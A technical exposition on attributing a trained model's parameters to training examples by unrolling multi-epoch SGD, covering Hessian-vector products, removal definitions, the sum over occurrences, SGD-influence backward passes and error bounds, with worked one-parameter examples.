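# Attributing a model's final parameters to training examples by unrolling multi-epoch stochastic gradient descent

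## Repeated examples in training and how their effect is defined

Training data attribution traces a trained model's behaviour back to examples in its training data. If a language model repeats a false claim, for instance, someone may want to know which training texts contributed to this and how the model would behave without them. Retraining without each example in turn would answer the question, but a dataset of a million examples would need a million training runs. Attribution methods try to estimate the answer from the original run alone. One family of methods, called unrolling, treats the whole training run as a single computation and differentiates through its steps.

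An example's effect is harder to estimate when training passes over the data more than once. The example is then used in several updates, and each one after the first starts from a model that the example has already changed.

### How training uses the same example several times

A model has parameters, a list of p numbers collected in a vector θ. The loss ℓ(z, θ) is a number that measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on example z. Its gradient ∇ℓ(z, θ) is the vector of the p partial derivatives of the loss, one per parameter. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the other way. At step t, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a small group of B examples, the mini-batch, averages their gradients and updates the parameters:

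θ_{t+1} = θ_t − (η_t / B) Σ ∇ℓ(z, θ_t), with the sum over the examples z in mini-batch t.

The learning rate η_t sets the step size. Training starts from θ_0, usually chosen at random, and ends at θ_T after T steps.

An epoch is one pass through the dataset. In random reshuffling, which *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling* (2025) says is widely used, the training program reshuffles the data before each epoch and goes through it in that order. An example occurs at a step if it is in that step's mini-batch. With random reshuffling, each example occurs exactly once per epoch, and so K times in K epochs. Some analyses instead assume that the program draws examples with replacement, which makes the number of occurrences random.

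Small models have long been trained on repeated examples, because one small step captures only a little of what a model can learn from an example. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 images for 25 epochs. Early large language models mostly saw their text once, but this has changed as computing power has outgrown the supply of good text. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) recounts the usual rule of thumb that returns diminish beyond about four epochs, but notes that the model Phi-4 kept improving for up to 12 epochs on synthetic data. According to *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), the tolerable number of epochs grows with the training budget per parameter. With enough repetition, however, a language model starts to memorise, and its loss on text outside the training set goes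 back up, as *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes.

Suppose a model with a single parameter θ is trained on two examples, A with loss ½(θ − 4)² and B with loss ½θ². Steps on A move θ towards 4, and steps on B move it towards 0. Training starts at θ_0 = 0 and runs for two epochs in the order A, B, A, B, with a learning rate of ½ and mini-batches of one example. The parameter goes from 0 to 2, then to 1, 2.5 and finally 1.25. A's first occurrence moved θ by 2 and its second by only 1.5, because by then θ was closer to 4 and the gradient was smaller.

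### The Hessian and its product with a vector

The Hessian H measures how the gradient depends on the current parameters. It is the gradient's Jacobian, the p × p matrix of derivatives of each gradient component with respect to each parameter, so its entries are the second derivatives ∂²ℓ/∂θ_i∂θ_j. If the parameters move by a small vector δ, the gradient changes by about Hδ.

Suppose θ_t is shifted by a small amount δ. The SGD step starts from the shifted point and computes its gradient there, so afterwards the shift is about δ − η_t H_t δ, where H_t is the average Hessian over the mini-batch. The step therefore approximately multiplies δ by the update matrix J_t = I − η_t H_t. In the one-parameter model, the Hessian is 1 everywhere and J_t is ½, so every step halves any earlier shift.

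For a model with a million parameters, the Hessian H has a trillion entries, too many to store. But unrolling only needs the product of H with a vector v, which can be computed without forming H by a method that dates to Pearlmutter in 1994. The method holds v constant and takes its inner product with the gradient, v_1 ∂ℓ/∂θ_1 + … + v_p ∂ℓ/∂θ_p. This is a single number that depends on θ, so ordinary software for computing gradients can differentiate it. Its derivative with respect to θ_i is the sum over j of v_j ∂²ℓ/∂θ_i∂θ_j, which is the i-th entry of Hv. For example, if ℓ = θ_1²θ_2 and v = (1, 2), the gradient is (2θ_1θ_2, θ_1²) and the inner product is 2θ_1θ_2 + 2θ_1². Differentiating that gives (2θ_2 + 4θ_1, 2θ_1), the same vector as multiplying v by the full Hessian.

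Computing a Hessian-vector product takes a small multiple of the compute needed for one gradient. *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (2019) gives 5 as a typical multiple. In a benchmark on ICLR Blogposts, a site attached to a machine-learning conference, a Hessian-vector product took two to three times as long as a gradient in the JAX framework, and four to five times as long for two of the three models in PyTorch. A single product therefore takes little compute, but an unrolling method may need one for every training step.

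### Four questions about one example

The question "What did example A do to this model?" can mean at least four things, which the literature does not always distinguish. In each case, the answer explains a change in some quantity, called the query, such as the loss on one test input. In the one-parameter model, the query can be the final value of θ.

Full removal means rerunning the same training with the example left out every time it occurs. *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) defines the rerun as using the same initial parameters and the same mini-batches without the example, while still dividing by the original batch size so that the other examples keep their weight. Without A, the parameter in the one-parameter model stays at 0, so full removal changes the result by −1.25.

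Single-occurrence removal leaves the example out at one step and keeps it at all others. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, call this the trajectory-specific leave-one-out. Skipping A at the first step changes the final parameter by −0.25, and skipping it at the third step changes it by −0.75. These changes add up to −1.00, while full removal changes the parameter by −1.25. They differ because, without the first occurrence, the second one's push is 2 instead of 1.5, and full removal takes away that stronger push. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulative SGD Influence Estimation for Data Attribution*, start from this gap.

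These two definitions are easy to confuse. Wang and colleagues credit the single-step definition to Hara and colleagues (2019), as do Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, but the definition in the 2019 paper drops the example at every step where it occurs. The two definitions agree in one-epoch training because each example occurs only once. They differ over several epochs, and a score that does well against one may do worse against the other.

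A third possibility is to change the example's weight by an infinitesimal amount. Bae and colleagues multiply the example's loss by 1 + ε at every occurrence. Setting ε = 0 gives the actual run and ε = −1 gives full removal, with a continuous path between them. The derivative of the query at ε = 0 is the slope at the start of that path. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) treat this derivative as a case of a metagradient, the derivative of a query with respect to a choice made before training. For example A, the final parameter is (1 + ε)(1.25 − 0.25ε), whose slope at ε = 0 is 1.00. Extrapolating this slope linearly to ε = −1 predicts a change of −1.00, but the true change is −1.25. The prediction equals the sum of the two single-occurrence removals because the derivative is a sum over occurrences.

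The derivative is appealing because it can be calculated without retraining. How well it predicts the effect of removing an example depends on how far the path bends between ε = 0 and ε = −1. A bend of a fifth, as here, is tolerable for many purposes. If the slope changes wildly with ε, even an exact derivative is a poor guide to deletion, which is why Ilyas and Engstrom restrict themselves to training procedures that are smooth in this sense.

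The last question is whether to average the effect over runs. Reshuffling could have put A and B in any of four orders over the two epochs, giving a final parameter of 1.25, 2.25, 1.5 or 2.5. Without A it is 0 in every case, so the average effect of full removal is −1.875. Real training also starts from random parameters, which adds variation. Bae and colleagues aim to estimate this average because, they argue, the effect in any one run may be "noisy and idiosyncratic". One could equally well average the effects of single-occurrence removals, or the derivatives.

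The choice between one run and the average seems to matter a lot. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) observe in *f-INE* that the same example can look critical in one run and irrelevant in the next. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) scored the same blocks of training text in runs that differed in random seed, batch size or optimizer, and found almost no rank correlation between the runs' scores (−0.01 to 0.09). However, the scores predicted the results of retraining well within their own run.

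Ilyas and Engstrom argue for asking about a single run. People with a particular model usually want to know about that model, and fixing the initial parameters and data order removes the randomness from the prediction. Predictions for a new run with an unknown seed have some irreducible error, because the dataset does not fully determine the result. A good single-run method can also estimate the average effect if it is repeated over many seeds, though this requires many runs. The average can also hide an example's effect on variability. In a small regression task that Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues built for *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), removing one example hardly moved the mean prediction but sharply widened the spread of predictions across runs.

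### The classical influence function

Before unrolling, the standard tool was the influence function, which comes from robust statistics and skips the training run. It assumes that training ends exactly at the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss over N examples, and that this minimum is unique. The average gradient is zero at a minimum and has to stay zero as the weight of example z changes. Solving for how the minimum moves gives an estimated parameter change of (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂) when z is removed, where H is the Hessian of the average loss at θ̂. The inverse makes the change large in directions where the loss is nearly flat and small where it curves steeply. Early stopping breaks the first assumption because, as Hara and colleagues point out, practitioners often halt training when the error on held-out data is lowest, and the parameters are then not at a minimum. (The one-parameter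 run stops at 1.25, while its minimum is at 2.) An optimizer that stops early has barely moved along the flat directions, so the formula can greatly overstate an example's effect there. Neural network losses are also non-convex, meaning that they can have many minima and regions that curve downwards, so there may be no unique minimum and H may have no inverse. In practice people evaluate the formula wherever training ended. It also gives two identical copies of an example the same score, even if one was used at the start of training and the other at the end, as Wang and colleagues note. The formula still has some basis for neural networks, since Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove, under other assumptions, that it approximates the unrolled derivative after long enough training.

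### How to score an attribution method

Most tests in this field compare predicted effects with those measured by retraining, and most of them compare orderings. Spearman correlation replaces each number with its rank in its list and takes the ordinary correlation of the ranks. Kendall correlation, or Kendall's tau, is the number of pairs of items that the two lists put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Both are 1 for identical orderings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. If a method ranks four examples correctly except that it swaps the last two, its Spearman correlation is 0.8 and its Kendall correlation is 0.67, so a score on one scale can't be compared directly with a score on the other.

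Neither measure depends on the scale of the predictions, so a method whose every prediction is ten times the true value still scores 1. Shi and colleagues therefore also report the root mean squared error, which does depend on scale. They add the Jaccard index of the predicted and true lists of most influential examples, which is the number of examples on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

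Deleting a single example usually has a tiny effect, which the noise of retraining can hide, so the linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests attribution methods on groups of examples. The tester draws many random subsets of the training data, retrains on each and records the query's value. The attribution method predicts that value for each subset by adding up the scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual values across the subsets, usually averaged over many queries. The test takes a lot of compute. Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets and retrained on each between 5 and 100 times with different seeds, for a total of 500 to 10,000 training runs per task.

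Because they repeat training with different seeds, their LDS tests predictions of the average effect. Ilyas and Engstrom also compute an LDS, but they keep the seed and data order fixed and drop a random 1% of the data, so theirs tests predictions of the effect in a single run. A method with an LDS of 0.9 under one protocol is therefore not necessarily better than a method with 0.5 under the other.

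## The product formula for an example that is sampled several times

Computing the derivative with respect to an example's weight takes only the chain rule, applied once per training step.

### The recursion

Give an example z the weight 1 + ε at every occurrence, and let δ_t be the number of times that z appears in mini-batch t. With random reshuffling δ_t is 0 or 1, but it can be larger if the training program draws examples with replacement. The parameters now depend on ε, and the SGD update becomes

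θ_{t+1}(ε) = θ_t(ε) − (η_t / B) [ Σ ∇ℓ(z_i, θ_t(ε)) + ε δ_t ∇ℓ(z, θ_t(ε)) ], with the sum over the examples z_i in mini-batch t.

Write r_t for the derivative dθ_t/dε at ε = 0. It is a vector of p numbers that gives the rate at which the parameters before step t move as z gains weight. To get r_{t+1}, differentiate the right-hand side term by term:

- The first term, θ_t(ε), contributes r_t.
- The gradients in the sum depend on ε only through θ_t, so their average over the mini-batch changes at the rate H_t r_t. This contributes −η_t H_t r_t.
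- The last term is ε times a gradient. By the product rule its derivative is the gradient itself plus ε times the gradient's rate of change, and the second part vanishes at ε = 0. This leaves −(η_t / B) δ_t g_t, where g_t = ∇ℓ(z, θ_t) is z's gradient in the actual run.

Together they give the recursion

r_{t+1} = J_t r_t − (η_t / B) δ_t g_t,

with the update matrix J_t = I − η_t H_t. It starts from r_0 = 0, since the initial parameters don't depend on the weight of any example. At a step without z, the update matrix transforms the shift that is already there. At a step with z, the same thing happens and z adds a new push.

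Mlodozeniec and colleagues compute r_t during training by updating it alongside θ_t. This requires memory for only one extra vector, however long the run is, but each example or group of examples needs its own vector. Scoring a million examples individually would require storing a million vectors, each with as many entries as the model has parameters.

The recursion above is for plain SGD. Momentum SGD and Adam also carry running averages of past gradients from step to step, so their recursion must also track the derivatives of those averages. For AdamW, a variant of Adam, Deng and colleagues use a state with 3p entries instead of p, but the step-by-step structure is the same.

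### The sum over occurrences

Applying the recursion three times gives

r_3 = −(1/B) [ η_0 δ_0 J_2 J_1 g_0 + η_1 δ_1 J_2 g_1 + η_2 δ_2 g_2 ].

The pattern continues for a run of T steps:

dθ_T/dε = − Σ_t (η_t / B) δ_t J_{T−1} J_{T−2} ··· J_{t+1} g_t, with the sum over t from 0 to T − 1.

Because δ_t is zero at steps where z is absent, only the steps that include z contribute, so an example seen once per epoch for K epochs has K terms. In each term, g_t is z's gradient at step t, and η_t / B is the factor by which the optimizer multiplied it. The product of update matrices then carries the resulting change in the parameters through the remaining steps. It begins with J_{t+1} because the change appears only after step t. If z occurs at the last step, no matrices remain and the product is the identity.

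The matrices have to stay in order, with the earliest step on the right, next to g_t, because reordering them can change the product. Suppose a model has two parameters and a learning rate of 1. A step on the loss ½θ_1² sets θ_1 to zero, while a step on ¼(θ_1 + θ_2)² changes both parameters by the same amount so that they sum to zero. If the ½θ_1² step comes first, it removes an earlier shift of (1, 0), and the shift stays at zero after the other step. If it comes second, the shift first becomes (0.5, −0.5) and then (0, −0.5).

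Sources use different sign conventions. Here, as in the paper by Bae and colleagues, a positive ε gives z more weight, so the predicted effect of removing z is −dθ_T/dε. Hara and colleagues write the sum for removal directly, so their sum has a plus sign. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use the weight 1 − ε, which also flips the sign. An implementation of their method should follow their recursion, because the closed form in their appendix has the wrong sign for that weight and uses the matrices J_t to J_{T−2} where the recursion gives J_{t+1} to J_{T−1}.

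To get the effect on a query f, take the inner product of its gradient at the final parameters with the result:

df/dε = ∇f(θ_T)ᵀ dθ_T/dε.

This is a single number, and it too is a sum with one term per occurrence.

### Why the sum is exact

The derivation is exact, even though the product J_{T−1}···J_{t+1} has the same form as it would for a quadratic loss. The Hessians are evaluated at the parameters the run visited, and the first derivative of the final parameters doesn't depend on higher derivatives of the loss. The losses need to be twice differentiable at those parameters, but they don't need to be convex, and training doesn't need to have reached a minimum.

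*Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2017) proves the general version. It treats a training step as any smooth function that takes the current state (the parameters plus any other variables the optimizer stores) and a vector of m adjustable quantities, and returns the next state. If the state has d entries, each step has a d × d matrix of derivatives with respect to the previous state and a d × m matrix of derivatives with respect to the adjustable quantities. The chain rule then yields the same sum of products. The paper also derives this sum by treating each training step as a constraint in an optimization problem and solving for the Lagrange multipliers.

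The m quantities can be example weights. In one experiment, Franceschi and colleagues gave a weight between 0 and 1 to each of 5,000 handwritten digits, half of which had corrupted labels. They used the derivatives to adjust the weights to lower the error on clean validation data, with a cap on the total weight. This identified corrupted examples, which is some evidence that the derivatives carry useful information about individual examples.

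Earlier occurrences of z affect later ones in two ways, and the sum over occurrences includes both. First, the gradient g_t at a later occurrence is computed at parameters that the earlier occurrences have already moved. Second, giving z slightly more weight increases its contribution to the update at its first occurrence, which changes z's gradient at the next one. The first occurrence's term accounts for this change because the update matrix of the later step includes z's own Hessian. The derivative leaves out effects proportional to ε² and higher powers, which matter when removing z entirely.

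*Unrolling SGD* (2021) uses a cruder expansion for machine unlearning, the attempt to undo an example's effect on a finished model. Its simplest method multiplies the example's gradient at the initial parameters by the learning rate and the number of epochs, then divides by the batch size. This treats all occurrences of the example as identical and ignores what happens between and after them.

The derivative holds fixed the initial parameters, the learning rates and the contents of every other mini-batch slot. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that, in this kind of analysis, reducing an occurrence's weight changes the path of training but not the distribution of later data. That is fine for an ordinary dataset, but if a model's behaviour helps determine what data it sees next, an example can also have an effect through that data, which the sum leaves out.

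### A calculation with two examples

If A's target in the earlier one-parameter model is 2 instead of 4, A's loss becomes ½(θ − 2)². B's loss, the learning rate of 0.5 and the order A, B, A, B stay the same. The parameter now goes from 0 to 1, 0.5, 1.25 and finally 0.625, and every update matrix is still 0.5.

| Step | Example | θ before the step | A's gradient g_t | A's push −ηg_t | Steps still to come | A's contribution to dθ_4/dε |
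|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0 | −2 | 1 | 3 | 1 × 0.5³ = 0.125 |
| 1 | B | 1 | | | 2 | |
| 2 | A | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 |
| 3 | B | 1.25 | | | 0 | |

The derivative is 0.125 + 0.375 = 0.5. The recursion gives the same answer, with r taking the values 0, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.5. As a check, rerunning the four steps with ε = 0.01 gives a final parameter of about 0.62999, which is 0.00499 higher than before. Dividing this increase by ε gives 0.499, and the ratio approaches 0.5 as ε shrinks.

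A's first push is larger than its second, but it contributes only a quarter of the total because three later steps each halve it. One of these is A's own second step. Increasing A's weight raises θ before that step, which weakens A's gradient there. Treating the second gradient as fixed would omit this halving, making the first contribution 0.25 and the total 0.625, which is 25% too high. The method from *Unrolling SGD* would count the first push twice and give 2, four times the true derivative.

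### Editing an example's contents

The same derivation works for a change in what an example contains. Let x be the example's contents, such as the d pixel values of an image, and suppose that an edit to x applies at every occurrence. The edit has no effect on the weights. It changes z's gradient directly, at a rate given by the mixed Jacobian

M_t = ∂g_t/∂x,

which has p rows and d columns. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th component of the gradient changes as the j-th pixel gets brighter. Putting M_t in place of g_t gives

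dθ_T/dx = − Σ_t (η_t / B) δ_t J_{T−1} ··· J_{t+1} M_t.

The update matrices are the same as before because they come from the same run. The result is a p × d matrix, whereas the weight derivative was a vector with p entries. Multiplying this matrix on the left by the query's gradient gives a row of d numbers, one per pixel. Each number is the rate at which the query changes as that pixel changes.

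In the two-example calculation, let x be A's target. A's gradient is θ − x, so its mixed Jacobian is −1 at every step. The two occurrences contribute 0.5 × 0.5³ = 0.0625 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so moving A's target by one unit should move θ_4 by 0.3125. Changing the target to 3 moves θ_4 from 0.625 to 0.9375, as predicted. The prediction is right even for such a large edit because θ_4 is a linear function of the target here. In a neural network, it would hold only for small edits.

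For an image with 784 pixels and a model with a million parameters, the mixed Jacobian would have 784 million entries. The method for Hessian-vector products also works here and avoids storing this matrix. Differentiating the inner product with respect to the pixels instead of the parameters gives vᵀM_t directly.

Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, used derivatives of this kind to create training data. They started with ten blank images, one labelled for each digit from 0 to 9, and differentiated through training with respect to every pixel. They repeatedly adjusted the pixels so that a model trained on the images would do well on 10,000 real digits. This small demonstration shows that the derivatives can guide large changes to the training data if one recomputes them as the data changes.

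*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) also gives a version of the classical influence function for edits to a training example. It multiplies the mixed Jacobian by the inverse Hessian at the end of training, whereas unrolling uses a product for each occurrence of the example. For changes that can't be made gradually, like swapping one word for another, the paper shifts weight from the old version of the example to the new one, so the difference between the two gradients replaces the mixed Jacobian. The same substitution works in the unrolled sum, where g_t is replaced by the new version's gradient minus the old version's, both at θ_t. The result is the derivative at the start of the swap, so using it to predict the effect of the complete swap is an extrapolation.

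An example's weight and its contents can matter to very different degrees. If the model fits an example perfectly when it is sampled, g_t is zero and giving the example slightly more weight at that step does nothing, but the mixed Jacobian can still be large. If θ were exactly 2 when A was sampled, changing A's weight at that step would have no effect, but moving its target would have as much effect as at any other value of θ.

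Something similar seems to happen in practice. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open language models with one to seven billion parameters in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They used influence functions to choose the 2.5% of training examples estimated to most affect whether the model declines to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing their responses with refusals consistently made the models decline more often, and had a larger effect than rewriting random examples in the same way.

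This shows that a small effect from reweighting an example is poor evidence that the example's contents don't matter. I wouldn't read it as a test of the mixed-Jacobian formula, because Luo and colleagues ranked examples by an approximation of the classical influence of their weights, and rewriting a response is far from an infinitesimal edit.

### What curvature does to early and late occurrences

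The product of update matrices is easiest to understand one direction at a time. The Hessian has p perpendicular eigenvectors, and it multiplies each one by an eigenvalue λ, which is the curvature of the loss in that direction. If the Hessian and the learning rate η stay constant, each SGD step multiplies a shift along the eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, and n steps multiply it by (1 − ηλ)ⁿ.

With η = 0.1 and a curvature of 1, each step keeps 90% of a shift in the parameters, so only 0.5% remains after fifty steps. With a curvature of 0.01, 95% remains. Bae and colleagues say that training "forgets" in high-curvature directions and retains information in low-curvature ones. This happens because the other examples' gradients push the parameters back to where they would have been, quickly in steeply curved directions and hardly at all in flat ones.

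Negative curvature, where the loss bends downwards, makes a small shift grow, because two nearby starting points on either side of a ridge move apart. At a curvature of −1 and the same learning rate, fifty steps multiply a shift by 117. A very large positive curvature can also amplify a shift. Once ηλ is above 2, each step overshoots so far that the shift grows and changes sign.

Suppose an epoch has fifty steps and an example comes up at the last step of each of four epochs. In a direction with curvature 1, the last occurrence keeps its whole push, the one before it keeps 0.5%, and the first two keep almost nothing, so the example's effect there is roughly that of its last occurrence. In a direction with curvature 0.01, the four occurrences keep 86%, 90%, 95% and 100% from first to last, so their pushes nearly add up. With negative curvature, the first occurrence can outweigh all the others.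 Whether early or late occurrences matter more therefore depends on which directions the example pushes in and which ones the query is sensitive to.

The effect of each occurrence also depends on the size of its push. An example's gradient often shrinks as the model learns to fit it, which makes early pushes larger. Many training runs also lower the learning rate towards the end, which makes late pushes smaller but also brings the late update matrices closer to the identity, so they remove less of the earlier shifts. Halving the learning rate roughly doubles the number of steps needed to shrink a shift by the same fraction.

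The curvature reading also explains how unrolling relates to the classical influence function. Suppose that every step uses all N examples, and that neither the Hessian H nor the example's gradient g changes. The sum is then −(1/N) S g, where

S = η Σ_t (I − ηH)^t, with the sum over t from 0 to T − 1.

*Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) derives this operator for small changes around a trained model. In a direction with curvature λ it multiplies the gradient by (1 − (1 − ηλ)^T)/λ, while the influence function multiplies it by 1/λ. For fifty steps at η = 0.1, the two compare as follows:

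| Curvature λ | Part of a shift left after 50 steps | Unrolled multiplier after 50 steps | Influence function's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 3.95 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 4.88 | 100 |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | undefined |
| −0.1 | 1.64 | 6.45 | −10 |

The product formula and the influence function agree where the curvature is high, because training has had time to converge in those directions. At a curvature of 0.01 the influence function is about twenty times too large, and at −0.1 it has the wrong sign. More training closes the gap in directions with positive curvature. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained a small network to predict concrete strength, the correlation between the two methods' predictions rose to about 90% late in training.

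In real training, the Hessian and its eigenvectors change from step to step, so the product doesn't split neatly into separate directions. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, measured how much this matters in a network small enough to compute the whole product. The network had 4,810 parameters and was trained to classify handwritten digits over 25 epochs of SGD with momentum. They computed the matrix of derivatives of the final parameters with respect to the initial ones, and then its singular values, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches or shrinks a set of perpendicular directions.

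About 3,000 of the singular values were extremely close to 1, and shifts in those directions ended training pointing nearly the same way as they started, so training left them almost unchanged. About 750 values were below 1. Another 500 or so were above 1, some by orders of magnitude, which Belrose and Scherlis attribute to the loss being non-convex. The simple picture is therefore fairly accurate for this one tiny network, but the proportions could be quite different in a large one.

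They also shifted the initial parameters and trained again to test how large a shift the derivative could accurately predict. Along a typical unchanged direction, it predicted the response almost perfectly even for shifts of size 1,000. Along the most amplified direction, it became inaccurate at a shift between 0.1 and 1. This is a problem for early occurrences with large amplified effects, because their derivative is largest in the directions where it becomes inaccurate at the smallest shifts. If training converges to a saddle point (a point with zero gradient from which the loss still falls in some directions), Mlodozeniec and colleagues expect the derivative to grow without limit.

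Flat directions become more common as training goes on. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016) computed full Hessians at intervals during the training of very small networks and found that the eigenvalues concentrate at zero. Early occurrences may still have little lasting effect on the model, since a direction can be flat because it has no effect on the model's outputs for ordinary data. Belrose and Scherlis found that their unchanged directions barely affected predictions on test images but did affect predictions on white noise. An ordinary training example has little gradient along such directions, and a shift along them would hardly affect an ordinary query.

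Early occurrences of an example probably matter most in directions with low but nonzero curvature. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, split influence estimates by curvature and found that the low-curvature parts were essential for good estimates. Their experiment concerned influence functions, but an unrolled product preserves the effects of early updates in these same directions. A calculation that covers only the last epoch would therefore miss the effects of earlier occurrences in the directions where they persist most.

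## SGD-influence and the retracing of training steps

Hara and colleagues turned the sum over occurrences into an attribution method in 2019. They wanted to do data cleansing, which means finding training examples whose removal makes a model more accurate. Because early stopping makes the influence function unreliable, they defined an example's effect through the training run itself. They call this effect SGD-influence, and it is the change in the parameters, at any given step, from removing all its occurrences.

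### From one epoch to several

Suppose first that training lasts one epoch and example z occurs only at step s. Leaving z out there shifts the parameters by (η_s / B) g_s, and the later update matrices carry this shift to the end of training. This gives the one-epoch estimate of the final SGD-influence Δ_T:

Δ_T ≈ (η_s / B) J_{T−1} J_{T−2} ··· J_{s+1} g_s.

This is one term of the sum over occurrences, with the sign for removal. It is exact if the losses are quadratic. Otherwise it is approximate, because the Hessian along the actual run differs from the Hessian between the two runs.

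For K epochs, Hara and colleagues apply the one-epoch estimate to each of the K occurrences of z and add up the results. The total is the exact derivative with respect to z's weight, but it has a second source of error as an estimate of full removal. When z comes up again, H_t includes z's curvature, which is absent from the run without z. Shi and colleagues later corrected this mismatch.

### The backward pass

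Most users want to know the effect on a query, not on every parameter. Let u be the query's gradient at the final parameters. The predicted change in the query is then uᵀΔ_T, and there are two ways to compute it. One is the forward recursion, which needs a separate pass for each example. Hara and colleagues start with u instead, which is the same for all examples. Because the update matrices are symmetric,

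uᵀ J_{T−1} ··· J_{s+1} g_s = (J_{s+1} ··· J_{T−1} u)ᵀ g_s,

so they can carry u backwards from the end of training to step s and take its inner product with z's gradient there.

Their algorithm has two phases. During training, it stores three things at every step: which examples are in the mini-batch, the learning rate η_t and the parameters θ_t. The scoring phase then goes through the stored steps from last to first and does the following at each one:

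1. Load θ_t and compute the gradient of each example in the mini-batch.
2. Add (η_t / B) uᵀg_t to the score of each of these examples, using its own gradient.
3. Replace u with J_t u = u − η_t H_t u, which takes one Hessian-vector product on the mini-batch.

Scoring has to come before updating u, because the effect of an example at step t passes only through the steps after t.

In the first one-parameter model, where A's target is 4, θ went from 0 to 2, 1, 2.5 and 1.25. If the query is the final value of θ, u starts at 1 and the pass runs as follows:

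| Step | Example | θ before the step | Gradient | u | Added to the score (½ × u × gradient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | B | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 2 | A | 1 | −3 | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| 1 | B | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | A | 0 | −4 | 0.125 | −0.25 |

One pass scores both examples. A's score is −1.00 and B's is 1.50, while removing each one and retraining changes θ by −1.25 and 1.75, respectively. The estimates have the right signs and order, but both are too small in magnitude.

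### Compute and storage

The time for the backward pass grows with the number of steps, the batch size and the time it takes to compute one gradient, just as training time does. Because the backward pass computes Hessian-vector products, scoring every example for one query takes about as long as a few training runs.

A second query needs another pass, since it has a different u. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, arrange the scores in a matrix with one row per query and one column per example. A backward pass computes one row. A forward pass computes how one example changes the final parameters, and the inner products of that change with each query's gradient give the example's column with almost no extra computation. With 50,000 examples and 10 queries, the backward method needs 10 passes and the forward method needs 50,000. The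 forward method is better for finding the effect of 10 suspected examples on 50,000 queries, because it then needs only 10 passes.

Shi and colleagues count about n Hessian-vector products per step even when the forward passes for all n examples run side by side, because the mini-batch Hessian has to multiply a different vector for each example. The backward pass needs one per step.

Differentiation is linear, so a backward pass can also start from a weighted sum of query gradients. Hara and colleagues use this to score examples by their effect on the average loss over a validation set, which takes one pass regardless of the set's size. The effects on individual queries can't be recovered from these scores. Chen and colleagues combine backward passes for well-chosen sums with forward passes to approximate the whole matrix of example-query effects with fewer passes than there are queries.

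Storage is the bigger obstacle for large models. Suppose a model with p = 10⁸ parameters is trained for 30,000 steps in 32-bit precision. Each stored copy of the parameters takes 0.4 GB, so the whole run takes about 12 TB, which is large but feasible. Multiplying the update matrices explicitly is infeasible, because a single matrix, or the full product of them, has p² = 10¹⁶ entries and would take about 40 PB.

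Hara and colleagues note that, for SGD with momentum, the reversible training method of Maclaurin and colleagues can remove the need to store the parameters. A later approach reduces storage by saving only occasional checkpoints and rerunning the steps between them. *GUILD* (2026) uses this approach to attribute the behaviour of trained policies.

### How the error grows with training length

Hara and colleagues prove two bounds on the error of the one-epoch estimate, one for strongly convex losses and one for non-convex losses.

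In the strongly convex case, the curvature of every example's loss lies between two positive numbers λ and Λ in all directions, and the learning rate is at most 1/Λ. Define

h(a) = (η_s / B) ‖g_s‖ (1 − η_{s+1} a)(1 − η_{s+2} a) ··· (1 − η_{T−1} a).

z's push would shrink to this length if the curvature were exactly a at every later step. The error is at most √(2h(λ)² + 2h(Λ)²).

With a constant learning rate, this bound shrinks exponentially as more steps follow the occurrence, but the effect itself shrinks too. Hara and colleagues' proof shows that the true effect has norm at most h(λ), while the error bound is always larger than √2 h(λ). Predicting zero for every example would therefore have a better guarantee. The estimate is surely better than that in practice, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

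The shrinking error also doesn't carry over to several epochs, because an example that comes up in every epoch has always occurred recently, so its effect never fades. Suppose that every step uses the same mini-batch of four examples, one with loss ½(θ − 4)² and three with loss ½θ². Starting from θ = 0, training converges to θ = 1 with the first example and stays at 0 without it, so full removal changes the result by −1. The sum over occurrences converges to −0.75, and further training doesn't close the gap. Shi and colleagues state a multi-epoch bound for strongly convex losses that falls in proportion to 1/T, but this case meets their conditions throughout the run and contradicts the bound.

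For non-convex losses, Hara and colleagues assume that no gradient is longer than G, that the curvature is at most Λ in size, and that the Hessian changes by at most L per unit of distance. They also assume a learning rate proportional to γ/√T, so that longer runs take smaller steps. The error is then at most

exp(O(γΛ√T)) · γ² T G² L / Λ,

where O(·) hides a constant factor.

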